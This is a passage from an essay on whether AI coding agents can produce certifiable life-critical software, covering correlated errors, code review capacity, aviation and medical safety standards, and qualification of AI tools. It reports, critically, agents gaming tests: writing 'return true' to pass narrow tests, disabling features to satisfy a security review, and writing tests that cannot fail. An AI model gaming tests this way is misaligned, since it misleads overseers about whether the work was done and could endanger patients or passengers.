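Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They ran 69 attempts across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests then went through a million random tests.

The agents did better than the students in one respect, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.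 The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. They tried every group of three programs, and a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

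That is a worthwhile gain for most software. But the average group still failed 131 times in the million tests, and it would have failed less than once if the failures had been independent. A maker of life-critical software who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of at least 100.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

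Asking a model for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest value the problem allowed, and testing often misses these rare inputs. Nogueira and colleagues used several small or older models and left out very easy and very hard problems, so their percentages may not apply to the best current agents.

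More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made fewer errors, but their errors were more likely to match, even when the models came from different companies.

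Studies in other fields have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These results make it a poor default to assume that an agent and its tester will make independent errors, although they don't measure how often both will misunderstand a drug pump in the same way.

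Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. StrongDM's satisfaction score could be too high for the same reason. If the judge makes the same mistake about drug strength as the model that wrote the code, it will accept every overdose that results.

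The score is also weak for life-critical software because it counts all unsatisfactory runs equally. If satisfaction is 99.99% over 100,000 runs, the ten failures might be slow menus or fatal overdoses. A pump's maker would have to examine each failure separately and set much stricter limits for dangerous ones. Even then, the tests could provide little evidence about very rare failures.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

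An agent can also pass a correct test without doing what the test's author wanted. In StrongDM's early experiments, agents working against narrow tests wrote `return true`, which makes a function return "yes" whatever the input. If a test checks that a pump reports its air detector as working, such a function will pass even if the detector is broken.

Stanford Law School connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Stanford expects more capable agents to find shortcuts that are harder to catch.

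Willison quotes a recent example from a team that makes a game with AI agents. The team had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra apply fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. The model had secured the insecure features by switching them off, and left a note to turn them back on after the fixes.

This shortcut matters for life-critical software because many safety requirements are about what must never happen. A pump that never runs will pass every test of a limit of 10 millilitres an hour, even if a patient dies for lack of the drug. The tests must also check that the pump delivers the drug when it should.

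Other shortcuts are harder to spot than that one. Suppose every test of the air detector puts a bubble in the tube ten seconds after the pump starts. A program that always stops the pump after ten seconds would pass, and so would one that stops it only for bubbles of the size used in the tests. A tester who varied only the timing would expose the first program but not the second.

Hidden scenarios make such shortcuts harder, but each score still gives the agents some information about scenarios they never see. As with the cruise-control functions, the maker therefore needs a final set of tests that plays no part in development. Once the program has failed one of these tests and an agent has repaired it, the set has played a part in development and can no longer serve as the final check.

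### How much code people can review

A person who reads the code can notice an unexplained `return true`, and may know things about drugs or hospitals that the agent got wrong. Seemann says some research ranks code review among the more effective ways to find bugs, though reviewers still miss some. Human reviewers are also likely to struggle with different things than an AI model does, so the covariance in the formula should be lower for them than for a second agent.

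The amount of code makes it hard to check. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) lists the main findings of a retreat on the future of software development. The first is that verifying code, rather than writing it, is now the bottleneck.

A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours to review a program of 100,000 lines. If the reviewer can concentrate on this for four hours a day, that is 125 working days, or about six months. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a compiler of that length in two weeks. A company would need 13 such reviewers to keep up with them.

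Entrepreneur's *AI Wrote Your Code. Did Anyone Actually Check It?* describes a financial company that went from producing 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after it adopted AI tools, and soon had a million lines waiting for review. The article is an opinion piece that promotes a particular approach to testing, and it doesn't name the company, but the figures illustrate how AI-written code can accumulate faster than people review it.

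At 200 lines an hour, the old output required 125 hours of review a month, which two people could manage at four hours a day. The new output requires 1,250 hours a month, or about 16 people, and the backlog would take another 5,000 hours to clear. If the company keeps its two reviewers, they can leave most of the code unread or read ten times as fast, at less than two seconds a line. Reading faster may be worse, because the records will then show that somebody reviewed everything.

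A second reviewer helps less than you might expect, because both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. In an invented example, half the dangerous faults in a program are easy to see, and a reviewer finds 90% of them. The other half are hard to see, and a reviewer finds 30%. One reviewer therefore misses 40% of all the faults. If two reviewers' misses were independent across all faults, both would miss 16%. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, and nearly all of those are hard to see. This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again, with faults in place of inputs and reviewers in place of programs.

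AI agents can do some of the code review. In the Bun project, reviewing agents found memory errors that the Rust compiler had accepted. Agents are probably most useful for faults that are tedious to find but easy to recognize, which would leave people more time for questions such as whether the dose conversion is right. But people who rarely read code may get worse at it. Stanford Law School warns that confidence in the agents could gradually grow while people lose the skills needed to catch a serious failure.

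### Amazon's outages

The evidence that Amazon's recent outages happened because checking fell behind is weaker than it seems, although they are a popular example. According to Entrepreneur, Amazon's online shop had a series of major outages from late 2025, and a single incident in March 2026 led to 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors. Amazon then began a 90-day safety programme covering hundreds of critical systems.

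The article calls the code AI-generated and reports that Amazon blames the outages on bypassed approvals, missing safeguards and changes released without formal review. Those problems would be dangerous whoever wrote the code. The article doesn't show that the AI-written code was faultier than the code it replaced, or that a reviewer would have seen the faults. If Amazon's explanation is right, the outages are better evidence of the risk of skipping checks than of the risk of using AI-written code.

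They also show that a review procedure doesn't guarantee that every change gets reviewed. When review takes weeks and the code took an hour to write, people have a strong reason to bypass it, and that reason gets stronger as agents write more code.

A maker of life-critical software can release code only as fast as people can check it, which gives up much of the speed that made AI attractive, or it can decide which code most needs a human reader. In 40 hours of careful review, people can read 8,000 lines of a 100,000-line program. If those lines include everything that can change the dose, this may be a good use of that time, but someone first has to show that the other 92,000 lines can't change it.

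## What standards for life-critical software require

Regulators and customers usually expect the makers of life-critical software to follow a standard rather than decide for themselves how much of a 100,000-line program to check. Under the standard, the software is given a criticality level based mainly on the worst harm a failure could do. The higher the level, the more evidence the maker has to produce.

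| Standard | Field | Edition in force | Grades, from least to most demanding | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | 2011 | Levels E, D, C, B, A | Worst effect of a failure, from none (E) to loss of the aircraft (A) |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial plant | 2010 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far a safety function must reduce the risk |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | 2018 | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity of the harm, exposure to it, and the driver's ability to avoid it |
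| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | 2006, amended 2015 | Classes A, B, C | Worst possible injury: none (A), not serious (B), serious or fatal (C) |
| EN 50716 | Railways | 2023 | Basic integrity, then SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far a safety function must reduce the risk |

Level A is the most demanding grade for aircraft software, but class A is the least demanding for medical software.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. If the function works continuously, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows one per 100 million to 1 billion hours. If the function acts only on demand, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure per 10 to 100 demands, and SIL 4 allows one per 10,000 to 100,000.

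For software, IEC 61508 lists recommended development and checking methods at each level rather than requiring a test that demonstrates these rates. A maker who follows the methods can claim a matching "systematic capability". The distinction evidently confuses people, since Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the next edition, lists a clarification of it among the changes.

For cars, engineers score each possible failure on severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability by the driver (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Brakes that fail without warning at speed could score 3 + 4 + 3, which is ASIL D. The same failure would be ASIL C if it mattered only in a rarer driving situation, with an exposure of 3.

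The grade depends on how much harm a failure could cause, not on the length of the code. A 40-line program that can bring down an airliner is level A, while a million-line program that plays films to passengers is level E if its failure can't affect safety. The grade also depends on the software's current use. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator, covers the reuse of older software in a more critical role than the one it was approved for. The maker must first bring the software's development up to the higher level.

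### Revisions under way

Three of the five standards are under revision. The IEC, which publishes IEC 61508, registered the final text of a new software part for approval on 1 June 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a listing by Albania's standards body. Voting on part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma. The 2010 edition (IEC, 2010) still applies until the new one appears. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the new software part adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. That would be useful with AI agents, which kept breaking old features in Carlini's compiler project.

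The next edition of the software part of ISO 26262 is out for comment as a draft, according to ISO. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would not appear before 2027.

Sources disagree about how far the second edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has progressed. Johner Institute, a consultancy, reports that the committee received nearly 1,500 comments on its first draft and is preparing a second, so publication may not come until 2029. According to Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, the final draft stage began in May 2026. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaced the three safety classes with two levels, the upper one combining classes B and C. The old edition remains in use, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, corrected its German version in April.

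### DO-178C level by level

DO-178C gives the most detail about what evidence each grade requires. EASA accepts it as one way to show that aircraft software is safe enough, but a maker can propose another that gives an equivalent level of safety. A maker who chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for the software's level. Each objective is a result, such as source code that can be traced to requirements, and the maker can choose how to achieve it.

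The table takes its counts from Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* and its coverage rules from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which covers the previous version, DO-178B. "With independence" means that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Code coverage the tests must reach |
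|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft and deaths | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Minor injuries, much smaller safety margin | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Inconvenience, slightly smaller safety margin | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Rapita Systems, a testing company, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives with independence. Each figure is three higher than the other company's for the same level, so the two companies are probably counting the same rules differently.

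Level A has only two more objectives than level B: a stricter coverage measure, MC/DC, and a check on any machine code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source code. The bigger difference is that level A requires a separate checker for 12 more objectives than level B does.

The requirements drop most between levels C and D. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US regulator's engineers, explains that DO-178C dropped three development objectives for level D, including those on detailed requirements and source code. The maker still has to test the software against its main requirements, but doesn't have to measure how much of the code the tests ran. Generated code that nobody has read could probably meet many of the requirements at level D, where the worst failure would cause inconvenience and slightly reduce the safety margin.

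At the higher levels, independent checks done by a second AI agent would be much less independent than they are presumably meant to be, because agents often share mistakes. A maker might still be tempted to use one, since an agent that didn't write the code might seem to satisfy the rule's wording.

### Tracing code to requirements and tests

Spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to cut lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway so the brakes can work. If they rose during take-off, the aircraft could crash, so a safety assessment might put the software that raises them at level A.

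According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), level A software needs a documented chain from system requirements through two layers of software requirements to source code. In a simplified version of the spoiler software, the chain might look like this:

1. **System requirement:** the spoilers rise automatically after landing, and at no other time.
2. **High-level software requirement:** the program raises the spoilers if the pilots have armed them and the aircraft is on the ground.
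3. **Low-level software requirement:** the aircraft counts as on the ground if its wheels are carrying weight or spinning.
4. **Source code:** `deploy = armed and (weight_on_wheels or wheels_spinning)`

Tracing forward from each requirement shows whether any code implements it and any test checks it. Tracing each piece of code back to a requirement shows why the code is there. If code traces back to no requirement, certifiers call it extraneous and record a finding against the maker, even if the code works.

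Extra code can do things that nobody has considered. A routine that lowers the spoilers when two sensors disagree might protect against a broken sensor, or it might leave the aircraft without enough braking on a short runway, so someone has to decide whether the aircraft should have it.

Programmers often have to add details that the higher requirements leave open, such as how fast the wheels must turn to count as spinning. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. The FAA says the maker must record derived high-level requirements, give a reason for each, and pass them to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. An AI agent also makes many such choices, usually without listing them.

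### Four tests for one decision

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, such as whether to raise the spoilers, to come out both true and false.

Hayhurst and colleagues show that statement coverage establishes little. In one of their examples, a single test runs every statement in a short piece of code but would still pass if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and".

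Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. For each condition, meaning each true-or-false part of a decision, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition alone changes the decision's outcome.

The spoiler decision has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilots have armed the spoilers, B that the wheels are carrying weight, and C that the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough:

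| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

- **Tests 1 and 2 isolate A.** The wheels carry weight and don't spin in either test, so only the arming can explain the different results.
- **Tests 1 and 3 isolate B.** The spoilers are armed and the wheels aren't spinning, so only the weight differs.
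- **Tests 3 and 4 isolate C.** The spoilers are armed and the wheels carry no weight, so only the spinning differs.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, that means at least four tests rather than eight. With 36, it means at least 37 rather than about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions that large are rare, but software from five level A aircraft systems contained two logical expressions with 36 or more conditions. About 81% of the expressions had only one.

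Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a fatal mistake. Suppose an AI puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. But on a take-off run, when the wheels are spinning and nobody has armed the spoilers, the faulty program raises them.

Test 2 would expose the fault if it were replaced with a test in which the spoilers are unarmed and the wheels are spinning but carry no weight. The new set of four tests also satisfies MC/DC, so the coverage rule gives no reason to prefer it. The reason comes from the requirement, since a tester who reads that the spoilers must rise "at no other time" is likely to think of take-off.

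Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. Hayhurst and colleagues consider a program that must do something above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 are enough for MC/DC, but they would still pass if the program mistakenly used 10,000. Their tutorial recommends testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501.

Because coverage alone can miss such faults, DO-178C requires engineers to write tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Reading the code and writing a test that runs it isn't enough, because people who do this tend to assume the code's output is correct and can't discover that it leaves out a requirement. An AI agent told to raise coverage to 100% could easily make the same mistake.

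### A generated function without requirements

Suppose the only written requirement is an engineer's prompt, "write the software that raises the spoilers after landing". An agent returns 200 lines of code, including the decision with the misplaced brackets and a routine that lowers the spoilers when two sensors disagree.

The safety assessment still gives level A when an AI writes the code, because the spoilers could still cause a crash. The engineers then have to show that the requirements are accurate, unambiguous and verifiable, but all they have is the instruction. It doesn't specify how soon after landing the spoilers should rise, or what should happen if a sensor fails.

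Tracing stops for the same reason. The sensor routine has no requirement to trace to, so the engineers must either remove it or write a requirement and have the safety team assess it. A reviewer can notice that the code looks odd, but has no requirements to check it against. Testers can run all 200 lines, but they have no approved expected results to compare with the output.

The engineers could ask an agent to write the missing requirements from the code. It might produce a document in which every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to a test. But the code raises the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, so the agent would probably write that as a requirement. The tests would then pass even though the spoilers would still rise during take-off.

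A document like this can be a useful draft if someone who understands aircraft checks whether each requirement is right. They would probably catch the fault, because a wrong sentence about spoilers is easier to spot than a misplaced bracket. The engineers would then correct the code and test it against the corrected requirements. This would recover most of what was missing, but the AI would have saved them less time than it first seemed to.

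Generated code itself is nothing new in aviation. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), engineers combined handwritten code with code from Embedded Coder, a conventional generator that translates models. They traced the source code to requirements and analysed it for faults. With that kind of generator, people make the design decisions in the model before the tool writes any code. (A maker who wants to rely on a generator instead of checking its output has to qualify it as a tool.)

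### Five chatbots and the MISRA rules

DO-178C also requires makers to define coding standards and follow them. MISRA C++, which came from the car industry, is a common choice. It prohibits constructs that are legal in C++ but ambiguous or easy to get wrong, and tools can check most of its rules automatically.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked the free versions of five chatbots to write C++ code that "implements popular Checksum algorithms" and complies fully with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message that lets the receiver detect whether the message changed in transit. Umer then checked the code against the 2008 edition of MISRA C++ with the analysis tool PC-lint Plus.

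| Model | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, although the prompt asked for full compliance. The most common violation, accounting for 44 of the 155, was an automatic conversion between numbers that can be negative and numbers that can't.

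The violation counts make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. Umer found only one violation in the checksum algorithms themselves that was more than advisory, and ChatGPT corrected it when he pointed it out. He used one prompt, and the models are now old. A current agent could run the analysis tool itself and revise the code until no violations remained. The study also included no human-written code for comparison. In the AUMOVIO project described earlier, generated C scored better on such rules than the engineers' own code.

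Even a perfect score would show only that the code avoids certain risky constructs. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but was the only one that didn't compile. A checksum function could follow every rule and still calculate the wrong checksum, and the spoiler decision could follow them all with its brackets in the wrong place. The rules are still worth following because they remove some faults with little effort and make code easier to review.

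### Can generated code be certified?

Many regulatory consultants think a vibe-coded program can never get through the FDA's approval process for medical devices, according to Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026). They reportedly consider such code too opaque, too dependent on unchecked libraries, and too loosely connected to requirements. This summary comes from Innolitics, which disagrees with the consultants and doesn't name them.

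Innolitics, which develops medical software and advises on FDA approval, disagrees, arguing that no code is compliant in itself, whether a person or an AI wrote it, because compliance depends on the evidence about the code. It points out that people once expected the FDA to reject agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles instead of fixing all the requirements at the start. But IEC 62304 never required a particular order of work, and the FDA has cleared devices whose makers worked this way.

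Innolitics gives the hypothetical example of cardiologists who vibe code a program that detects early heart failure from a wearable heart monitor. The firm would keep most of their code, but it would write down the requirements, analyse what could go wrong, replace unsafe libraries, add code around the program to check its inputs and outputs, and test the whole system. It would then link every requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

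Innolitics has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the service it describes and offers "guaranteed" clearance. The cleared devices it gives as precedents used new ways of developing or packaging software, but it doesn't present any of them as vibe-coded. It also reports that the FDA has cleared 963 AI-enabled software devices since 2016. That figure counts products that contain AI, whether or not AI wrote their code.

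Still, the principle seems right. All the DO-178C evidence described above could in theory exist for a generated program, and code written by a person would need the same evidence. StarFish Medical's *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It*, from a company that develops medical devices, also recommends treating generated code like any other software. But it recommends discarding code that the developer doesn't understand, even if it works, because the code might do things the developer hasn't noticed.

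The consultants have a better point when they say the evidence is hard to produce afterwards. In the heart failure example, a check on the program's output could reject a nonsensical result, but not a plausible wrong one, such as "no heart failure" for a patient who has the disease. To find such errors, the makers would need recordings from many patients with known diagnoses, including kinds of patient the cardiologists hadn't thought of. For some programs, this work and the necessary repairs could cost more than starting again.

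Innolitics acknowledges that the evidence "has to actually be true of the code". It also requires someone to review generated code before accepting it. So its argument supports certifying a program that began as vibe coding, but not putting unverified code into a device.

### Does following a standard make software safer?

The main criticism of these standards is that little data connects their processes with the failure rates that software achieves. Rapita Systems lists a maximum failure rate for each DO-178C level, including one in a billion for level A and one in 10 million for level B. Failures at level A must therefore be 100 times rarer than at level B, but level A adds only two objectives and some more independent checks. Nobody has shown that these additions make software 100 times more reliable, and the earlier calculations about testing imply that running the software could not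 establish this.

In 2001, Hayhurst and colleagues, who included an FAA engineer, wrote that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality, and that this was part of the reason for relying on structural coverage. The committee that later wrote DO-178C also relied on judgement. It thought the existing standard already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so it set out not to make compliance harder.

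Defenders of the standards can reply that the alternatives are worse. Even if we can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion, we can still require people to look for faults in several ways, each of which finds some that the others miss. Airliners have also flown for decades with software developed under these rules, and it is hard to find a fatal crash caused by software breaking its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Its design allowed this, so better tracing from requirements to code would not have prevented it.

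This record is reassuring, but it doesn't show which of the 71 objectives make the software safer. Some of the benefit may come from what people learn while they produce the evidence. An engineer who has to write down when the spoilers may rise, and then defend it to a colleague, has to think about take-off. If AI agents write the requirements, traces and tests as well as the code, a maker could have all the documents without anyone having done that thinking. People produced the evidence for the software behind the airliner safety record, so the record doesn't show how well the same process would work if agents produced it instead.

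## When the AI tool itself would have to be qualified

A maker who lets AI agents produce the evidence as well as the code is relying on tools to show that the product is safe. Aviation regulators already have a rule for this, which they developed for compilers, code generators and analysis tools. Either somebody checks the tool's output, or the maker shows that the tool is reliable enough for its output to go unchecked, which is called tool qualification.

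EASA (2026) applied the rule to AI-based tools in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors. EASA wrote, "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, "the tool should be qualified to a level commensurate with the associated ...".

The paper is meant for discussion and isn't binding, but DO-178C already has the same rule. According to Rapita Systems, a maker who uses a tool to meet one of the standard's objectives must qualify the tool if they don't verify its output. According to the standard, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the purpose of qualification is to ensure that the tool provides at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

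Under DO-178C, a maker can already use an unqualified language model to write the most critical aircraft software, provided that the model's code goes through all the checks that a programmer's code would. The standard doesn't require programmers to be qualified either, but it requires checks on their work because they make mistakes. Aircraft makers often leave their compilers unqualified too, because they test the compiled program.

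### How DO-330 grades tools

DO-330, which came out with DO-178C in December 2011, sets out how to qualify a tool. Its European twin, ED-215, has the same content. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as a method for aircraft software. The amount of evidence depends on the software's level and on what an error in the tool could do, for which DO-178C has three criteria:

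- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. Code generators are the usual example.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the maker also uses its results to justify dropping other checks.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, but it replaces only the check it performs.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives a code checker as an example of criterion 3. The checker compares source code with the coding rules, and the maker uses it only to show that the code follows those rules. An analysis tool would fall under criterion 2 if it showed that a program never divides by zero and the maker therefore also left out the tests for that fault. Leaving out those tests would remove one of the several filters that DO-178C relies on to catch errors.

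The table, from TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), gives the resulting tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, a maker can qualify a tool without information from its developer. The maker writes down what the tool has to do in the project and shows that it does this on the computers where it will run. TQL-4 also requires a description of each of the tool's functions, some detail about its architecture, and evidence that the tool does what the description states.

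For a TQL-1 code generator, Pothon compares the effort with that of developing the aircraft software itself. The tool's developer and user have to produce, among other things:

1. requirements for what the tool must do for its users, and a check that these are complete;
2. detailed tool requirements, including every rule for turning an input into code and what the tool does with a faulty input, so that it doesn't produce wrong code;
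3. a design and source code that follow from those requirements, with reviews of both;
4. tests of every requirement, with a measure of how much of the tool's own code they ran;
5. tests of every function the tool borrows from outside components, such as file-handling routines;
6. further tests in the user's own setup, and an analysis of the tool's known problems.

The fifth item applies only at TQL-1. If the developer automates some of this work with another tool, that tool may need qualifying too. TASKING adds that qualification applies to a single project, so a tool vendor can supply most of the evidence, but each customer still has to qualify the tool for its own project.

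### One model, used in two ways

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to write the level A spoiler software from the previous section, and the model misplaces the brackets, so that the spoilers rise during take-off whenever the wheels are spinning.

In the first version of the story, engineers write and review the requirements before anyone prompts the model. Someone who didn't do the prompting then compares the code with the requirements line by line. Testers write tests from the requirements, including one for the take-off run, and measure coverage. The misplaced bracket reaches an aircraft only if both the reviewer and the testers miss it, just as if a programmer had typed it. Because people verify its code, the model doesn't need to be qualified, but the maker saves only the time it takes to write the code.

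In the second version, the maker has used the model for a year, has seen few mistakes, and decides to skip the code review and the detailed tests. The model's output then goes into the aircraft without an independent check. Criterion 1 therefore applies at level A, and the model needs TQL-1. The maker would have to show that the model correctly translates every requirement of the kind it will receive, and a year of use with few mistakes is far from enough evidence of that.

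Seres (2025) writes in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a set of slides from the firm Astra Labs, that qualification under DO-330 is "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres concludes that makers must track everything an AI generates and whether anyone has reviewed it. Astra Labs sells an AI product for this sort of work, so it benefits if makers take the advice, but the advice follows from the rule anyway.

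I suspect few makers would openly choose the second version. They can more easily slide into it when reviewers can't keep up with the agents and start to skim. Nobody has decided to rely on the model, but its output is no longer "fully and independently verified", and the tool's exemption from qualification depended on that.

A maker could also keep human programmers and have the model check their code. That looks much easier, since a tool that only checks needs TQL-5 even for level A software, and TQL-5 requires nothing from the AI company. But the maker still has to write down which errors the model must find, in terms specific enough to test (unlike "any mistake in the logic"), and show that the model finds them.

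Tests written by a model raise the same problem. In an example from Seres, a model has to test a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets the expected temperature by calling the same function, so the test can never fail.

### The method for cars

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result by a different method. Engineers first judge the tool's impact. If an error in the tool could neither put a fault into the car's software nor hide one, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they rate their confidence in preventing or detecting such an error as high, medium or low. With high confidence, the tool needs no qualification. Medium and low confidence lead to two further grades, and the evidence required depends on both the grade and the software's ASIL.

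A model that writes brake software at ASIL D could certainly insert a fault. If people thoroughly review and test all of its code, the engineers can claim high confidence that they would catch an error, and the model does not need to be qualified. If nobody checks the code, confidence is low, and the model falls into the most demanding grade.

TASKING lists four common ways to qualify a tool across safety-critical industries: proof in use, evaluation of the tool's development process, development under a safety standard, and testing the tool. ISO 26262 includes all four, but at ASIL D it recommends the last two over the others when confidence is low.

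Proof in use requires a record of the AI tool's failures in comparable work, with a version that hasn't changed in any important way. Millions of programmers use the same few models, but popularity among web developers doesn't provide that record.

TASKING says that civil aviation permits only testing as a way to qualify the tool. Pothon describes a small exception. If a checking tool is already qualified at TQL-5, and records from its use show that certain other checks never found anything it had missed, the maker can propose dropping those checks and moving the tool up to TQL-4.

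The weak point of the car method is its estimate of how likely errors are to be detected. A team can point to its review procedure and claim high confidence even if its reviewers are months behind. DO-330 starts from the simpler question of whether anyone verified the output, but a maker can overstate that too.

### What a qualified code generator looks like

Ansys's SCADE includes KCG, a code generator that can be qualified at TQL-1 and that aircraft makers have used for flight controls. Engineers give it a diagram, or the equivalent text, in a language whose every symbol has one exact meaning, rather than a description in English. For the spoilers, an "or" block would combine the two wheel signals, and an "and" block would combine the result with the arming signal. KCG then turns each block into C code according to fixed rules.

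Pothon sums up the purpose of qualifying such a generator as "What is in the model is in the code", where the model is the engineers' diagram. The qualification covers only the translation from diagram to code, so somebody still has to check the diagram against the requirements. If an engineer connects the wheel-speed signal to the wrong block, the generator will reproduce that mistake in code that raises the spoilers on take-off.

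In return, the maker can skip most of the review of the generated source code. The only remaining tasks are to work out the code's memory use and worst-case running time, which is possible only once the code exists, and to confirm that the generator processed every input file.

The maker may also need fewer tests. Pothon describes three arrangements. In the most permissive one, the generator's qualification and tests on a representative set of diagrams replace the detailed tests of the aircraft software. The developer and user do that work once, but ordinary tests must be repeated for every new version.

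### What a language model lacks

KCG has repeatable behaviour, a stable version, a known development history, and a specification of its correct output. A language model that writes code from ordinary language has none of these by default, though some would be easier to supply than others.

**A stable version** is the easiest requirement to meet. A maker can download a published model, or pay a company to keep one version available, and use only that version. But the maker will still be using that model when much better ones exist. The FAA requires an impact analysis when a qualified tool changes. With an ordinary tool, engineers can often show that an edit affects only one function and retest that part. Retraining can change every number in a language model, so a new version would probably have to go through the whole qualification process again.

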